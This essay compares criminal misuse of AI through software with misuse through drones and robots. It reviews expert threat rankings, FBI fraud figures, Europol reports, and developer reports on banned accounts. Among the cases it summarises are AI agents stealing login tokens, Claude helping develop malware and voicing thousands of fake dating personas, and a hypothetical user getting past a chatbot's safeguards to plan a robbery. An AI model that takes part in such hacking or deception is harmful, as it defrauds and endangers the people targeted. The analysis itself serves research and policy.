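# Why criminals have misused AI less through drones and robots than through software, and whether that will last

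## Deciding what to compare: crimes by software and crimes by machine

In AI-enabled crime, offenders use artificial intelligence as a tool. In most cases that reach the news, they work entirely through computers, using cloned voices, fake videos, and phishing messages that software writes and sends. A smaller group of cases involves moving machines, mainly drones, which smugglers, cartels and insurgents now fly in large numbers. Published threat rankings usually place the digital crimes above the physical ones. Whether that order is right, and whether it will last, depends first on which crimes are counted as digital and which as physical.

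Criminologists usually divide AI crime into crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI, and *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on AI agents that break rules, starts from this split. Examples of the three are a fraudster using a voice cloner, a hacker corrupting the data on which a model trains, and an AI agent doing something unlawful of its own accord. This classification is little help in comparing drones with deepfakes, since both fall under crimes with AI. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) lists AI-powered drones for targeted killings next to online social engineering, as two examples of AI as a tool. A 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which the University of Cambridge helped to produce, is closer to the comparison needed here because it treats cyber-attacks separately from attacks with drones and other physical systems.

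Robotics researchers call AI on the physical side "embodied AI", which Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, define as systems that are grounded in the physical world and learn through perception and action. They concede that the term is partly marketing, meant to set recent work apart from older robotics. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker who subverts an ordinary model typically gets harmful content out of it, whereas an attacker who subverts a robot can cause injury or property damage. That contrast is a little too neat, since a victim of fraud loses real money, but the two kinds of misuse do differ in how harm reaches the victim.

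An analyst needs to keep four cases apart.

Digital misuse is harmful use of AI that takes effect entirely through computers and media. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes executives who authorised transfers of millions after fraudsters deceived them with AI-generated voices or video.

In AI-assisted physical crime, AI helps with planning, design or software, and people carry out the act. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who gets past a chatbot's safeguards, has it help plan a bank robbery, and then robs the bank in person.

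People can commit crimes with remotely piloted machines without using an AI model. In November 2026 a South Carolina man received a federal sentence for trying to smuggle contraband into a prison by drone, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Drone Contraband Delivery at South Carolina Prison Leads to Federal Sentence* (2026).

In a crime with an autonomous machine, software steers the machine or makes the choices during the act. The usual example is an imaginary burglar robot, small enough to enter through a letterbox or cat flap, that fetches the keys or opens the door for a human accomplice.

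In the bank robbery, a person carried out the crime and no machine did anything in the bank. It is the easiest case to misclassify as physical AI crime, because it was physical and involved AI. The robber still had to deal with the guards, the cameras and the getaway himself, and a better robot would not have changed that. If analysts count such cases with crimes by robots, the total for physical AI crime will rise whenever someone consults a chatbot before committing a physical crime.

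### How a small drone flies, and what its software already does

Most consumer drones are quadcopters, with four rotors on a light frame. Two rotors spin clockwise and two anticlockwise, so their twisting effects on the body cancel out. If all four speed up, the drone climbs. If the two on the left speed up, the left side rises, the drone tilts to the right, and part of its thrust pushes it that way. The drone turns on the spot by speeding up the two rotors that spin one way and slowing the other two.

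No person could manage four motors directly, because the aircraft doesn't level itself and every small disturbance grows. An onboard computer therefore runs a control loop many times a second. It measures the tilt, compares it with the tilt the pilot asked for, and changes the motor speeds to shrink the difference. In a lesson on drone control, the engineering-software company MathWorks describes a gust of wind tipping a drone and the controller returning it to level flight. But the drone slides sideways while it is tilted, so it ends up level in the wrong place. To hold a position, a second loop around the first compares the drone's location, usually found by satellite positioning, with where it should be, and tilts the drone to bring it back.

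Pilots can choose how much of this to use. *Flight Modes (Multicopter)*, a guide to the free and open-source autopilot PX4, lists several manual modes, and both the easiest and the acrobatic one count as piloted flight. In the easiest, the drone brakes to a stop and holds its position against the wind when the pilot lets go of the sticks. In the acrobatic mode, letting go only stops the rotation, and the pilot has to control everything else.

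The same guide also describes modes in which the autopilot steers. The drone can fly a route uploaded beforehand, climb and return home, circle a point, or follow a beacon. Consumer products have gone further. DJI, the Chinese company that makes many of the world's consumer drones, advertises its Mini 5 Pro with flight along preset waypoints, obstacle detection and avoidance, a return home that can work without satellite signals if the drone has memorised the way in good light, and a tracking mode that keeps a moving subject such as a cyclist in frame. DJI's (2021) manual for an earlier model already describes an aircraft that follows its subject automatically while sensing obstacles. DroneXL's *DJI Mini 5 Pro Focus Track User Guide (POI, Spotlight and ActiveTrack)* (2025) explains tracking to beginners, as part of a series for first-time buyers.

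These functions form a ladder, on which each step hands the machine something that a person did before.

| Step | What the software does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilising itself | Keeps the drone level and, in some modes, in place | Steers throughout |
| Flying a set route | Steers from point to point | Picks the route and the destination |
| Following a chosen target | Recognises the subject in the camera picture and stays with it | Picks the subject |
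| Choosing a target | Picks what to act on, from a general description | Switches the machine on |

The most important legal distinction is between following a target and choosing one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) describes autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Their user therefore cannot know in advance who or what they will strike, or exactly when and where. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses almost the same test. Whether any drone has met it in combat is disputed. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays one unconfirmed account of a test in 2024. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, states both that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself and that Russia is already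 fielding fully autonomous systems. Because the word "autonomous" is easily used in contradictory ways, it helps to ask which step of the ladder a given machine was on.

Engineers use their own scales, which have more steps. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020) reviews one that puts radio-controlled drones at level 0 and drones that execute a pre-planned mission at level 1, with eight more levels above. *Recent Advancements in Deep Learning Applications and Methods for Autonomous Navigation* (2023) adapts the scale for self-driving cars to drones, with satellite guidance at level 1, "follow me" and "track target" at level 2, and full automation at level 5 as a theoretical ideal. Both scales put the drones an ordinary buyer can get near the bottom. But they grade how well a machine copes with flying, and for crime, who picks the victim matters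 at least as much. A landmine, for example, chooses its victim in a crude way but cannot move. The four-step ladder therefore ranks how much people hand over to the machine, and a higher step is not necessarily harder to engineer.

Real cases will span more than one step. A smuggler who loads a route into a drone and lets it fly is no longer simply steering it by remote control, although he chose the destination himself. The workable convention is to classify a crime by the highest step it depended on, so a drone with a tracking mode that the offender never switched on counts as a piloted drone.

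### What it means for physical crime to lag

The claim that criminals misuse AI less through machines than through software can mean that there are fewer cases, that the cases do less harm, or that AI plays a smaller part in them. People switch between these meanings without noticing, even though machines can rank lower than software on one and higher on another.

In a hypothetical city, police record 1,000 frauds with cloned voices in one year, which cost the victims $2 million in total, and 10 attacks with piloted drones, which kill four people. The frauds are a hundred times as common, but the drone attacks do more harm. At $10 million a life, roughly the value US regulators use when they weigh safety rules, the deaths come to $40 million, twenty times the losses from fraud. If only crimes that depend on AI are counted, however, all of them are frauds, because every fraud needed a voice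 model and the drones needed only a person with a controller.

All three statements are true of the same city. Incident counts support the first most readily, but it is weaker than it looks. Reported incidents of criminal AI content are rising, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled crimes is limited. Some victims of a cloned voice never learn that it was synthetic, whereas a drone that comes down in a prison yard is hard to miss. For that reason alone, the digital count is probably too low. The physical count has a different flaw, because records of a drone's presence rarely include what its software was doing.

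Which meaning to use depends on the purpose. A police force dividing its budget should consider harm, whatever caused it. When the question is whether criminals are misusing AI, only AI's role matters, so a thousand drones flown by people count for very little.

### The next-best means

Measuring a technology's contribution requires a comparison with what the person would have done without it. For example, a pharmacy might send parcels across an estuary by courier or by drone. The courier drives round by road, which takes 50 minutes and costs $12. The drone crosses the water in 10 minutes for $9, but it cannot lift more than two kilos, and strong wind grounds it one day in five. The courier is the pharmacy's next-best means, or what it would use if the drone were not available. The drone's marginal advantage is the $3 and 40 minutes it saves compared with the courier, but only on days when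 it can fly and for parcels it can lift, so it has no advantage for a five-kilo parcel.

Now suppose the town opens a footbridge that lets a cyclist make the trip in 12 minutes for $6. The drone works as well as it did before, but it no longer has an advantage. Marginal advantage depends on the situation as much as on the machine, so a list of what drones can do is a poor guide to how much crime they will cause.

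An offender's version of the sum has one more term, the risk of arrest. Roughly, the value of a method is

V = pG − C − qL

where p is the chance that the method works, G the gain if it does, C the cost, q the chance of arrest and L what arrest would cost the offender. The marginal advantage of a machine is its V minus the V of the next-best means. Nobody can fill in these numbers precisely for a real criminal, and many offenders do not calculate like this. The formula is still useful for seeing where an advantage could come from.

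Hashish smuggling across the Strait of Gibraltar illustrates these terms. Piazza (2026), in *Droni al servizio del narcotraffico*, reports that Spanish police broke up a network that used drones to fly loads of up to twenty kilos from Morocco to Spain. A boat carries far more, so the gain per trip is smaller by drone, but a drone is faster and exposes the traffickers less. They evidently thought the lower risk was worth the smaller loads. For smuggling into a prison, the alternatives are a visitor, a bribed guard or a throw over the fence, so the same drone offers a different advantage.

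The test applies equally to software. A fraudster without a voice cloner can still phone someone, pretend to be their grandson and blame a cold for sounding different. Only the extra victims or money gained through the clone should be attributed to AI. Attributing all digital fraud losses to AI, while counting drones only where they are shown to add something, would predetermine the result.

### The objection that piloted drones are not AI

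If people steer nearly all the drones that criminals use, those drones may not belong in a study of AI misuse. A radio-controlled drone scores zero on the engineers' scale above. It stays level through feedback control, which is much older than machine learning and involves no learning. By Perlo and colleagues' definition, a drone that only holds itself steady for its pilot is closer to a classical robot than to embodied AI. Many consumer drones do carry learned vision software for tracking subjects, but that doesn't make a crime AI misuse if the offender flew by hand.

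Crimes committed with piloted drones do not belong in a count of AI-enabled crime, because including them would overstate how far physical misuse of AI has come.

Piloted drones are evidence about criminals' demand for machines. Crime with autonomous machines may be scarce because offenders have no use for machines at a distance, since guns, couriers and hired hands are cheap and robots are a nuisance. Piloted drones count against that explanation, because criminals who hire drone pilots clearly want what the aircraft can do. Amaya (2026), in *Drones are becoming organized crime’s weapon of choice in Latin America*, describes governments there struggling to keep up with criminal groups that have adopted drones. Europol, the EU's law enforcement agency, has found a market in which drone pilots sell their services online, according to the Irish Examiner's *We must match drone and robot tech*.

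A piloted drone already puts distance between the offender and the crime and can fly over walls, so criminals who use drones do not necessarily want autonomy. Autonomy could remove the need for a skilled pilot, for a radio link that trees or jamming can cut, and for some of the labour. CSIS estimates that a single strike in war by an FPV drone, which its pilot flies through a live picture from its camera, takes a crew of three to six people. For an offender considering an autonomous drone, the best alternative is usually a piloted one, so the advantage of autonomy should be measured against piloted drones. Comparing it with a gun or a speedboat would credit autonomy with everything that remote control had already achieved.

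So the popularity of piloted drones fits two opposite forecasts. Offenders may need only a software update to let their drones fly themselves, or piloted drones may already give them nearly everything they want. Counting more piloted flights won't show which forecast is right. It would be more informative to find an offender who had a piloted drone and a competent pilot available but still paid extra for a machine that could finish the job alone.

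## Reading the rankings that put physical AI crime below digital crime

Experts who rank digital AI crime above physical AI crime rely mostly on judgement, not on counts of cases. A workshop that University College London (UCL) ran in February 2019 is a good example, because the organisers set out their method in full. Over two days, 31 people rated crimes that AI might make possible within about fifteen years. Fourteen came from universities, ten from police, defence and other public bodies, and seven from companies. Most were based in Britain, and three came from Poland. The organisers had gathered possible crimes from research papers, the news and fiction, and delegates could add their own.

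### From sticky notes to scores

Delegates worked in groups of four to six and rated each crime on four measures:

- Harm is the damage to victims or society, including terror.
- Profit is how far offenders get what they want, which may be money but also fear or someone's ruined reputation.
- Achievability is how feasible the crime is, given the technology, its price and the practical work.
- Defeatability is how hard the crime is to prevent, detect or make unprofitable. The name is misleading, because a high score means that the crime is hard to defeat.

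The organisers told the groups to rate each measure separately, so delegates rated harm as if the crime had already succeeded. Otherwise an unlikely crime would have been marked down twice for being unlikely.

For each measure, a group had a grid of 16 squares, arranged in seven columns of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Delegates wrote the crimes on sticky notes and moved them around until they agreed, with the least worrying on the left. The organisers then scored the columns from −3 to +3. This method, called q-sorting, saves time because people argue about the extremes and not about the order of the middling crimes. But it records little more than order. A group that thought one crime was a thousand times as harmful as another could still place it only a few columns further right.

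The organisers then averaged the groups' scores for each crime. To standardise these averages, they subtracted the average over all crimes on each measure and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose six groups give attack drones 2, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 1 for harm, an average of 1.5. If harm averages 0.3 over all crimes, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the drones' standardised harm is (1.5 − 0.3) ÷ 0.8 = 1.5, or one and a half standard deviations above the average crime.

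Finally they combined the four numbers:

score = min[achievability + defeatability, harm + profit]

The first sum represents how likely it is that someone could carry out the crime successfully, and the second how harmful the crime would be. Because the score is the smaller of the two, a crime ranks high only if it is both feasible and harmful. Risk analysts more often multiply likelihood by impact, but that doesn't work with standardised scores, which can be negative. A crime at −2 on both sums would get 4, the same as a crime at +2 on both.

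The numbers in this example are invented, though they follow the direction of the delegates' comments.

| | Harm | Profit | Achievability | Defeatability | Harm + profit | Achievability + defeatability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drones | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Tailored phishing | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.2 |

Phishing is rated much less harmful than the drones but still ranks well above them. If the drones' harm doubled to 3, their harm and profit would add up to 3.5, but their achievability and defeatability would still add up to −1, and the score is the smaller of the two sums. Extra harm therefore can't raise the drones' score. It could if the score were a plain sum of all four measures. The drones would then start at 1 against 3.2 for phishing, and would overtake it if their harm reached 3.8. Under the workshop's formula, the drones draw level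 with phishing only if their achievability and defeatability together rise by 2.2, because drones become easier to use, harder to stop, or both.

The organisers admitted that they did not know how to weight the four measures, and called the result only broadly indicative. Standardising also means that the average crime always scores zero, so no score would change if every crime became easier by the same amount. The method can therefore rank crimes but cannot show whether the overall danger is growing.

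### Where the delegates put the machines

The organisers report rating 18 crimes but describe 20, of which six are rated high, eight medium and six low. Fake audio and video of real people ranked highest. A machine carries out the act in four of the 20.

| Crime | Rating | What counted for it | What counted against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | Very harmful and, delegates thought, highly achievable | Barriers and traffic restrictions that already stop ordinary vehicles |
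| Military robots in criminal hands | Medium | Potentially very harmful and profitable | Military secrecy, which made the ratings guesswork |
| Autonomous attack drones | Medium | High potential harm | Physical barriers that give protection in many places |
| Burglar robots | Low | A narrow task, so easier to build than other robots | Small local crimes, and letterbox cages that would stop them |

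One of the four machine crimes rated high (25%), against five of the other sixteen (31%). The difference is small, and with only four machine crimes it could not mean much anyway. The two groups also overlap, since one of the sixteen, the disruption of AI-controlled systems, could cause power cuts and traffic jams. The exercise shows that delegates worried less about attack drones and burglar robots than about phishing and fake video, but it does not support a general rule that physical AI crime ranks below digital.

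The reasons behind the rankings matter more than the order, because other people can check them. Drones ranked lower mainly because walls, nets and roofs stop them whether a person or an AI is flying. Burglar robots ranked low because each would help with only one break-in at a time, whereas a phishing program can write to a million people as easily as to one. Under the ranking formula, drones would become more worrying if they got easier to use, but a cheaper burglar robot would stay near the bottom as long as each burglary is small.

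More generally, the organisers wrote that AI is better suited to "a bank fraud" than "a pub brawl", because it works most easily where everything is already on a computer. Criminals can also copy, share and sell a digital technique once someone has developed it. This explains well why software came first, but the argument is about AI in 2019. Even then the organisers described robotics as advancing rapidly, and they did not claim the argument would always hold.

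Driverless cars are an odd entry in the top group. Delegates rated them easy to defeat, so under the formula they must have needed a high achievability rating to get there. Yet fully driverless cars were not then available, and the organisers expected that an attacker would have to override extensive safety systems. The rating was probably influenced by attacks in 2016 and 2017 in Nice, Berlin, London, Barcelona and New York, in which people drove vehicles into crowds. Those attacks are evidence that a van with a driver is a dangerous weapon, but not of what a driverless van would add for attackers, most of whom would otherwise use one with a driver.

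Recent experience with drones had the opposite effect. The organisers remarked that drones were "not typically used for crimes of violence" at the time, and mentioned drug deliveries into prisons and disruption to transport. That may have been a fair description of crime in Britain, but it was already out of date for war zones.

### Forecasters who worried more about machines

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford with specialists in drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism, and looked about five years ahead. It did not rank threats, but it did compare the record of physical and digital attacks. Human-piloted drones and ground robots were already doing major harm in some conflicts, including drone attacks by the Islamic State and Hamas, while Brundage and colleagues knew of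 no publicly documented cyber-attack that used AI. AI did not steer those drones either, so the comparison does not show that AI was being misused more through robots than through software.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that AI would increase the danger from machines mainly by saving labour. One person could direct many drones, and someone without a pilot's skill could do what previously took training. Attackers might also be more willing to act if they were far away and never saw the victim. The report noted that software spreads faster than hardware, and that other researchers often reproduce new algorithms within days or weeks. Its story of a cleaning robot that kills a finance minister is invented, so it isn't evidence that such attacks are likely. The labour argument is stronger, but it depends on autonomy working outside demonstrations, and the report acknowledged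 that much of robotics had not improved nearly as dramatically as image recognition.

Brundage and colleagues disagreed with the UCL delegates about defence. They argued that protection against robots is expensive, so airports and military bases buy it while crowded public places go without. Digital defences are easier to extend, because a company like Google can improve one spam filter and protect everyone who uses it, whereas physical defences have to be installed at each site. The UCL delegates took nearly the opposite view. They thought phishing and fake video were hard to stop because they spread by so many routes, and drones were easy to stop because barriers work.

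Both can be right about different places. Whether netting over a prison yard stops drones is a question about one site. The cost of protecting everywhere a drone might go is a much bigger question, and an attacker who can choose the target will choose a place without a net. The workshop's single rating for defeatability had to cover both questions. I expect the delegates are closer to right about prisons, and Brundage and colleagues about street markets, but nobody can settle it without data on how often protected sites keep drones out.

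### Europol's 2025 report

Europol's Innovation Lab addressed the same subject in *The Unmanned Future(s)*, published on 8 December 2025, when there were more cases to draw on. According to Riehle (2026), in *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*, Europol treats 2022 as the turning point when organised crime began using unmanned systems in the air, on the ground and in the water. Europol calls the result "crime-at-a-distance" and sees it growing out of "crime-as-a-service", in which specialists sell criminal skills to other criminals.

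The UCL organisers thought digital crime would spread because people could sell its techniques, but the trade in drone pilots shows that people can sell physical services too. However, a pilot serves one customer at a time, while a seller of phishing software can serve thousands. Hired pilots let people who cannot fly use drones, but each flight still takes just as much labour.

Europol also agreed with Brundage and colleagues on defence. Unmanned Airspace's *Europol sets out the future of drone use and threats* quotes its finding that police have limited capacity to counter hostile drones at scale, and that there is now "a substantial gap" between the threat and the protection. This is partly because most counter-drone equipment comes from the military, which only has to stop the drone. Police also have to avoid injuring people underneath, and they want the aircraft intact so they can find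 out who flew it. A gap in police equipment does not show that walls or nets would fail, so it bears on only part of the delegates' reasoning.

According to the same report, sightings of unidentified objects often attract the press and tie up resources, then turn out to be ordinary aircraft or something else harmless. Analysts who count drone sightings without checking them will therefore overstate the threat.

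Europol's scenarios for 2035 are weaker evidence than the claim about 2022, which researchers can check against case records. In the scenarios, swarms have replaced single drones. Futurism's *Crimes of the Future* describes criminals hijacking autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. Hart (2025), reporting for The Verge, notes that Europol presents the document more as foresight than as forecast. Such scenarios help police plan, but they give no probabilities, so nothing that happens before 2035 can show them to be wrong. Europol also uses the report to request more investment and joint purchasing, which gives it some interest in the threat looking large.

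### The case for expecting little change

For terrorism, the sceptical view is that AI will matter most in propaganda and planning. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a CSIS brief of July 2026, Subrahmanian and Daniel Byman expect AI to make recruitment, fundraising by fraud, disinformation and attack preparation cheaper and quicker, but not to transform the attacks themselves. The Islamic State's branch in Khorasan, for example, used AI to produce fake news bulletins after the attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall in March 2024.

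HSToday's *Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Terrorism by Expanding Existing Threats* summarises the brief's argument that armed groups prefer methods they know to be reliable and cheap, such as firearms, bombs and vehicles. These groups are short of money and cannot risk failure, so an untested machine would have to be a better choice than all of these. The brief adds that many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, which a chatbot's advice cannot fix. It predicts a modest rise in the competence of less skilled attackers rather than a wave of sophisticated plots.

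One of its own cases shows how hard it is to measure AI's contribution. Indian investigators allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn how to make a weapon. That would be AI-assisted physical crime, but because he also used YouTube, ChatGPT may have added a lot, a little or nothing to what he could have learned without it.

A May article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the counterterrorism centre at West Point, reaches a similar verdict. It argues that generative AI can make some terrorist activities more efficient and extend their reach, but that there is limited evidence it changes the nature of terrorism. The article is about software that produces text and media, so it supports the sceptics on chatbots but leaves open what software that steers a drone might do. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*,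 object more generally to terrorism researchers' habit of picturing extremists as quick and skilful adopters of every new technology.

In the CSIS brief, however, Subrahmanian and Byman write that many terrorist groups have already adopted drones, and that cheap image-recognition software could improve them. These groups' preference for proven methods may therefore only have delayed their use of drones until drones were proven. Subrahmanian and Byman also consider terrorist groups generally less capable than profit-driven criminal organisations, so the brief is a poor guide to what a wealthy cartel will buy.

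### How such exercises go wrong

The panels are small. The UCL workshop had six groups, and the organisers said they had too little data to analyse in detail how far the groups differed. The forecasts are also not independent. The UCL organisers had read Brundage and colleagues before they wrote their list of crimes, so where the two agree, it is partly because the UCL list borrowed from the earlier work.

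News coverage also influences these rankings. During the workshop, news broke of a text generator that its makers thought might be too dangerous to release, and the organisers used the story to support the high achievability rating for AI-written fake news. They acknowledged that worries about elections and disinformation had shaped the discussions. A panel meeting in Mexico City in 2026 would have seen different news, and I doubt it would describe drones as rarely violent.

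Vague categories are the biggest problem with these rankings. The organisers merged autonomous attack drones with drone swarms and averaged the delegates' ratings, but a swarm is much harder to put together than a single drone. If delegates had given the swarm −1 for achievability and the single drone +1, the merged category would get 0, which is wrong for both. Piloted drones had no rating of their own, so a long list of attacks by piloted drones cannot by itself show that the delegates misjudged autonomous ones.

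The meaning of "harm" was unclear too. Delegates rated AI-assisted stalking low, and the organisers explained that this was because each case has a single victim, not because stalking does little damage. In effect, crimes with many victims got higher ratings, which is a reasonable priority for a government but a strange one for a police officer helping a single victim. This also favours software crimes from the outset. The organisers also admitted that the "profit" of a terrorist attack and that of an embezzlement are not really comparable.

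### Claims that evidence could overturn

"Drones are easy to defeat" is too vague to test until someone specifies which drones, what kind of site, and the cost to the defender. A testable version would be that sites with nets and detectors stop most drone deliveries and spend less on doing so than the deliveries would have cost them. The other forecasts need to be made specific in the same way.

| Claim | Where it comes from | What would count against it |
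|---|---|---|
| Physical barriers keep drones out at a bearable cost | UCL workshop | Drones regularly get past protected sites, or protection costs far more than the harm it prevents |
| Crimes by machine do not scale as crimes by software do | UCL workshop | One offender directs many machines, and the cost per victim falls towards that of digital fraud |
| AI adds more to digital crime than to physical crime | UCL workshop | Offenders who already have competent pilots pay extra for autonomy |
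| Attackers with robots will outpace defenders | Brundage and colleagues | Successful attacks fall while the number of drones rises |
| Organised crime has used unmanned systems in the air, on land and in water since 2022 | Europol, as Riehle reports | Case records show almost nothing but aerial drones, or just as much use before 2022 |
| Armed groups prefer proven methods, and AI helps them mainly with propaganda and planning | Subrahmanian and Byman | Groups give up guns and vehicles for drones with onboard AI, although the older methods still work |

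Records of piloted drones can test the claim about barriers, because a net works the same way whether a person or software is flying the drone. They can also show whether armed groups are abandoning their older weapons. They are nearly useless for testing the claim that AI adds more to digital crime than to physical crime, because they rarely show what the software did.

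## Measuring digital misuse as the baseline

Showing that criminals misuse AI less through machines than through software requires a figure for software misuse. The best official one comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where victims report online crime. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 and reported losses of $20.9 billion, up 26% from 2024. Of these, 22,364 complaints mention AI, with losses of $893 million. By this count, AI played a part in about 2% of reported online crimes and 4% of the money lost.

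### What the FBI counts as AI

The FBI's label means only that a complaint refers to artificial intelligence, so the count can include fraud that involved no AI and miss fraud that did. It would include a victim who put money into a fake fund that promised profits from an "AI trading robot", even if the fraudsters used no AI, but not a victim who spent weeks chatting with a language model and took it for a person.

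Investment frauds reported as involving AI cost victims $632 million, against more than $8 billion for investment fraud as a whole. The FBI concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap doesn't prove it, because it would look the same if most investment fraudsters hadn't used AI.

The breakdown by type of crime is still useful, though it covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints. The averages below are the FBI's loss figures divided by its complaint counts.

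| Type of crime | Complaints that mention AI | Their losses | Average loss with AI mentioned | Average loss for all complaints of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0m | $145,000 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3m | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5m | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0m | $30,000 | $40,000 |
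| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9m | $1,700 | $1,400 |

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier and asks for a payment. In three of these crimes the average loss is higher when victims mention AI, and in the other two it is lower, so AI does not make every fraud bigger. Even the higher averages may have another cause, since people who lose more have more reason to find out how the fraudster did it. Voice clones get a lot of press but account for little of the reported losses. Victims put their losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, at just over $5 million.

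IC3's figures cannot show a trend yet either, because IC3 did not record the AI label before 2025. That year's annual report was the first with a section on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The Federal Trade Commission, which collects its own fraud reports, puts 2025 losses at $15.9 billion, up 27% (Apetrei, 2026, *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report*), but these figures cover all fraud, with or without AI.

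Unreported crime is a much bigger unknown. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) relays an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, that the true cost of online crime in 2025 was $148 billion, including $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. Both figures are about seven times what victims reported to the FBI. The AI estimate therefore seems to be the FBI's figure multiplied by a general adjustment for unreported crime, and it adds nothing new about AI.

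Europe has no equivalent total. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), its yearly assessment of internet crime, rests largely on what national police forces report. It describes fraud as the fastest-growing area of organised crime, and reports that criminals use AI to write call-centre scripts and run voice bots that screen victims before a person takes over. The assessment is good evidence of how fraudsters use AI, but not of how much money they make from it.

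The FBI's AI label is almost useless for measuring AI use in hacking, because victims of a break-in can seldom tell what software the intruder used. Only 16 ransomware complaints mention AI, with no reported loss. The companies that supply AI models can see how their own customers use them.

### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so these were neither all the accounts Anthropic banned nor a random sample. They summarised what each account had done and matched the techniques to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, which produced 13,873 observations.

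Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. Two thirds (560) used it to help develop malware, while only 54 used it to move between machines inside a network, which attackers do after breaking in. The median account used 16 techniques in each half of the year.

The team also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up ratings of how threatening the user appeared, how much the model contributed, and how much harm followed or could have followed. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

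Because the parts of the score are added, unlike in the UCL workshop's formula, someone who builds working malware and never uses it can still score high. Guru and colleagues chose this to catch trouble early, and they warn that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. The rise to 56% therefore reflects more worrying requests, and nobody can convert it into victims or dollars. They add that better detection may explain part of the rise.

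A count of banned accounts can also overstate the number of offenders, because one offender may use several accounts. In a later case, Anthropic found two linked Iranian units using 16 accounts between them.

### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the most notable operations that the company's threat-intelligence team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which the team says are not typical misuse. Besides hacking and fraud, they include propaganda, surveillance and, in six cases, work connected with conventional weapons.

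The hacking cases stand out mainly because so few people carried them out. A single French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations in Europe, and broke into at least 14. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private, stole over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A group in China that included two undergraduates had Claude search network equipment for flaws, and one workflow found more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in a month.

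Headlines such as CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describe these cases fairly. But an investigator who picks the most notable operations will find successful ones, so the activist's 14 out of 42 is not a success rate for hackers in general. Anthropic also notes that none of the operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack, and that people still chose the targets and decided how to make money. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

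Anthropic describes only one fraud case in detail, a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a studio in China. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude voiced more than 4,700 invented personas that talked to at least 25,000 people who had been promised human company. The personas sent about 2.36 million messages, or about 94 per person. Users paid to keep chatting, but Anthropic gives no figure for what they lost. The deception wasn't visible within any single conversation because the studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app.

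The same studio used a second company's model to suggest replies for its human workers and an image model to make profile pictures. Each developer could see only its own part, so if all of them published counts of the scams they had stopped, this one could appear several times. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise reports that offenders increasingly appear to use several models, and the 2026 report of the same name adds that they typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. Other misuse appears in no company's records because no developer is monitoring it. Europol, for example, describes a dark-web trade in language models that sellers have built or altered to work without restrictions.

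### Why software crime grew first

Most of the advantages of software crime predate AI. The main one is that software is easy to copy, as the UCL organisers pointed out, and each copy costs almost nothing. One Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's cases found a way into an AI company's systems, then tried it with small changes on about thirty others in roughly four days.

Copying a scam message costs so little that a fraudster can do well even if only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, whereas a burglar with that success rate couldn't make a living. The fraudster also needs no skill in choosing victims, because the few people who reply have selected themselves.

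Digital offenders can also learn from failure quickly and fairly safely. A fraudster whose message gets no replies can change the wording and try again the same afternoon, without having lost a vehicle or gone to anyone's home. Hackers can rehearse in private. The group in China tested its attacks on its own copies of the products, and a Russian espionage operation used AI agents to rework its malware whenever security software recognised it. Offenders do risk arrest, but a failed message seldom leads to it.

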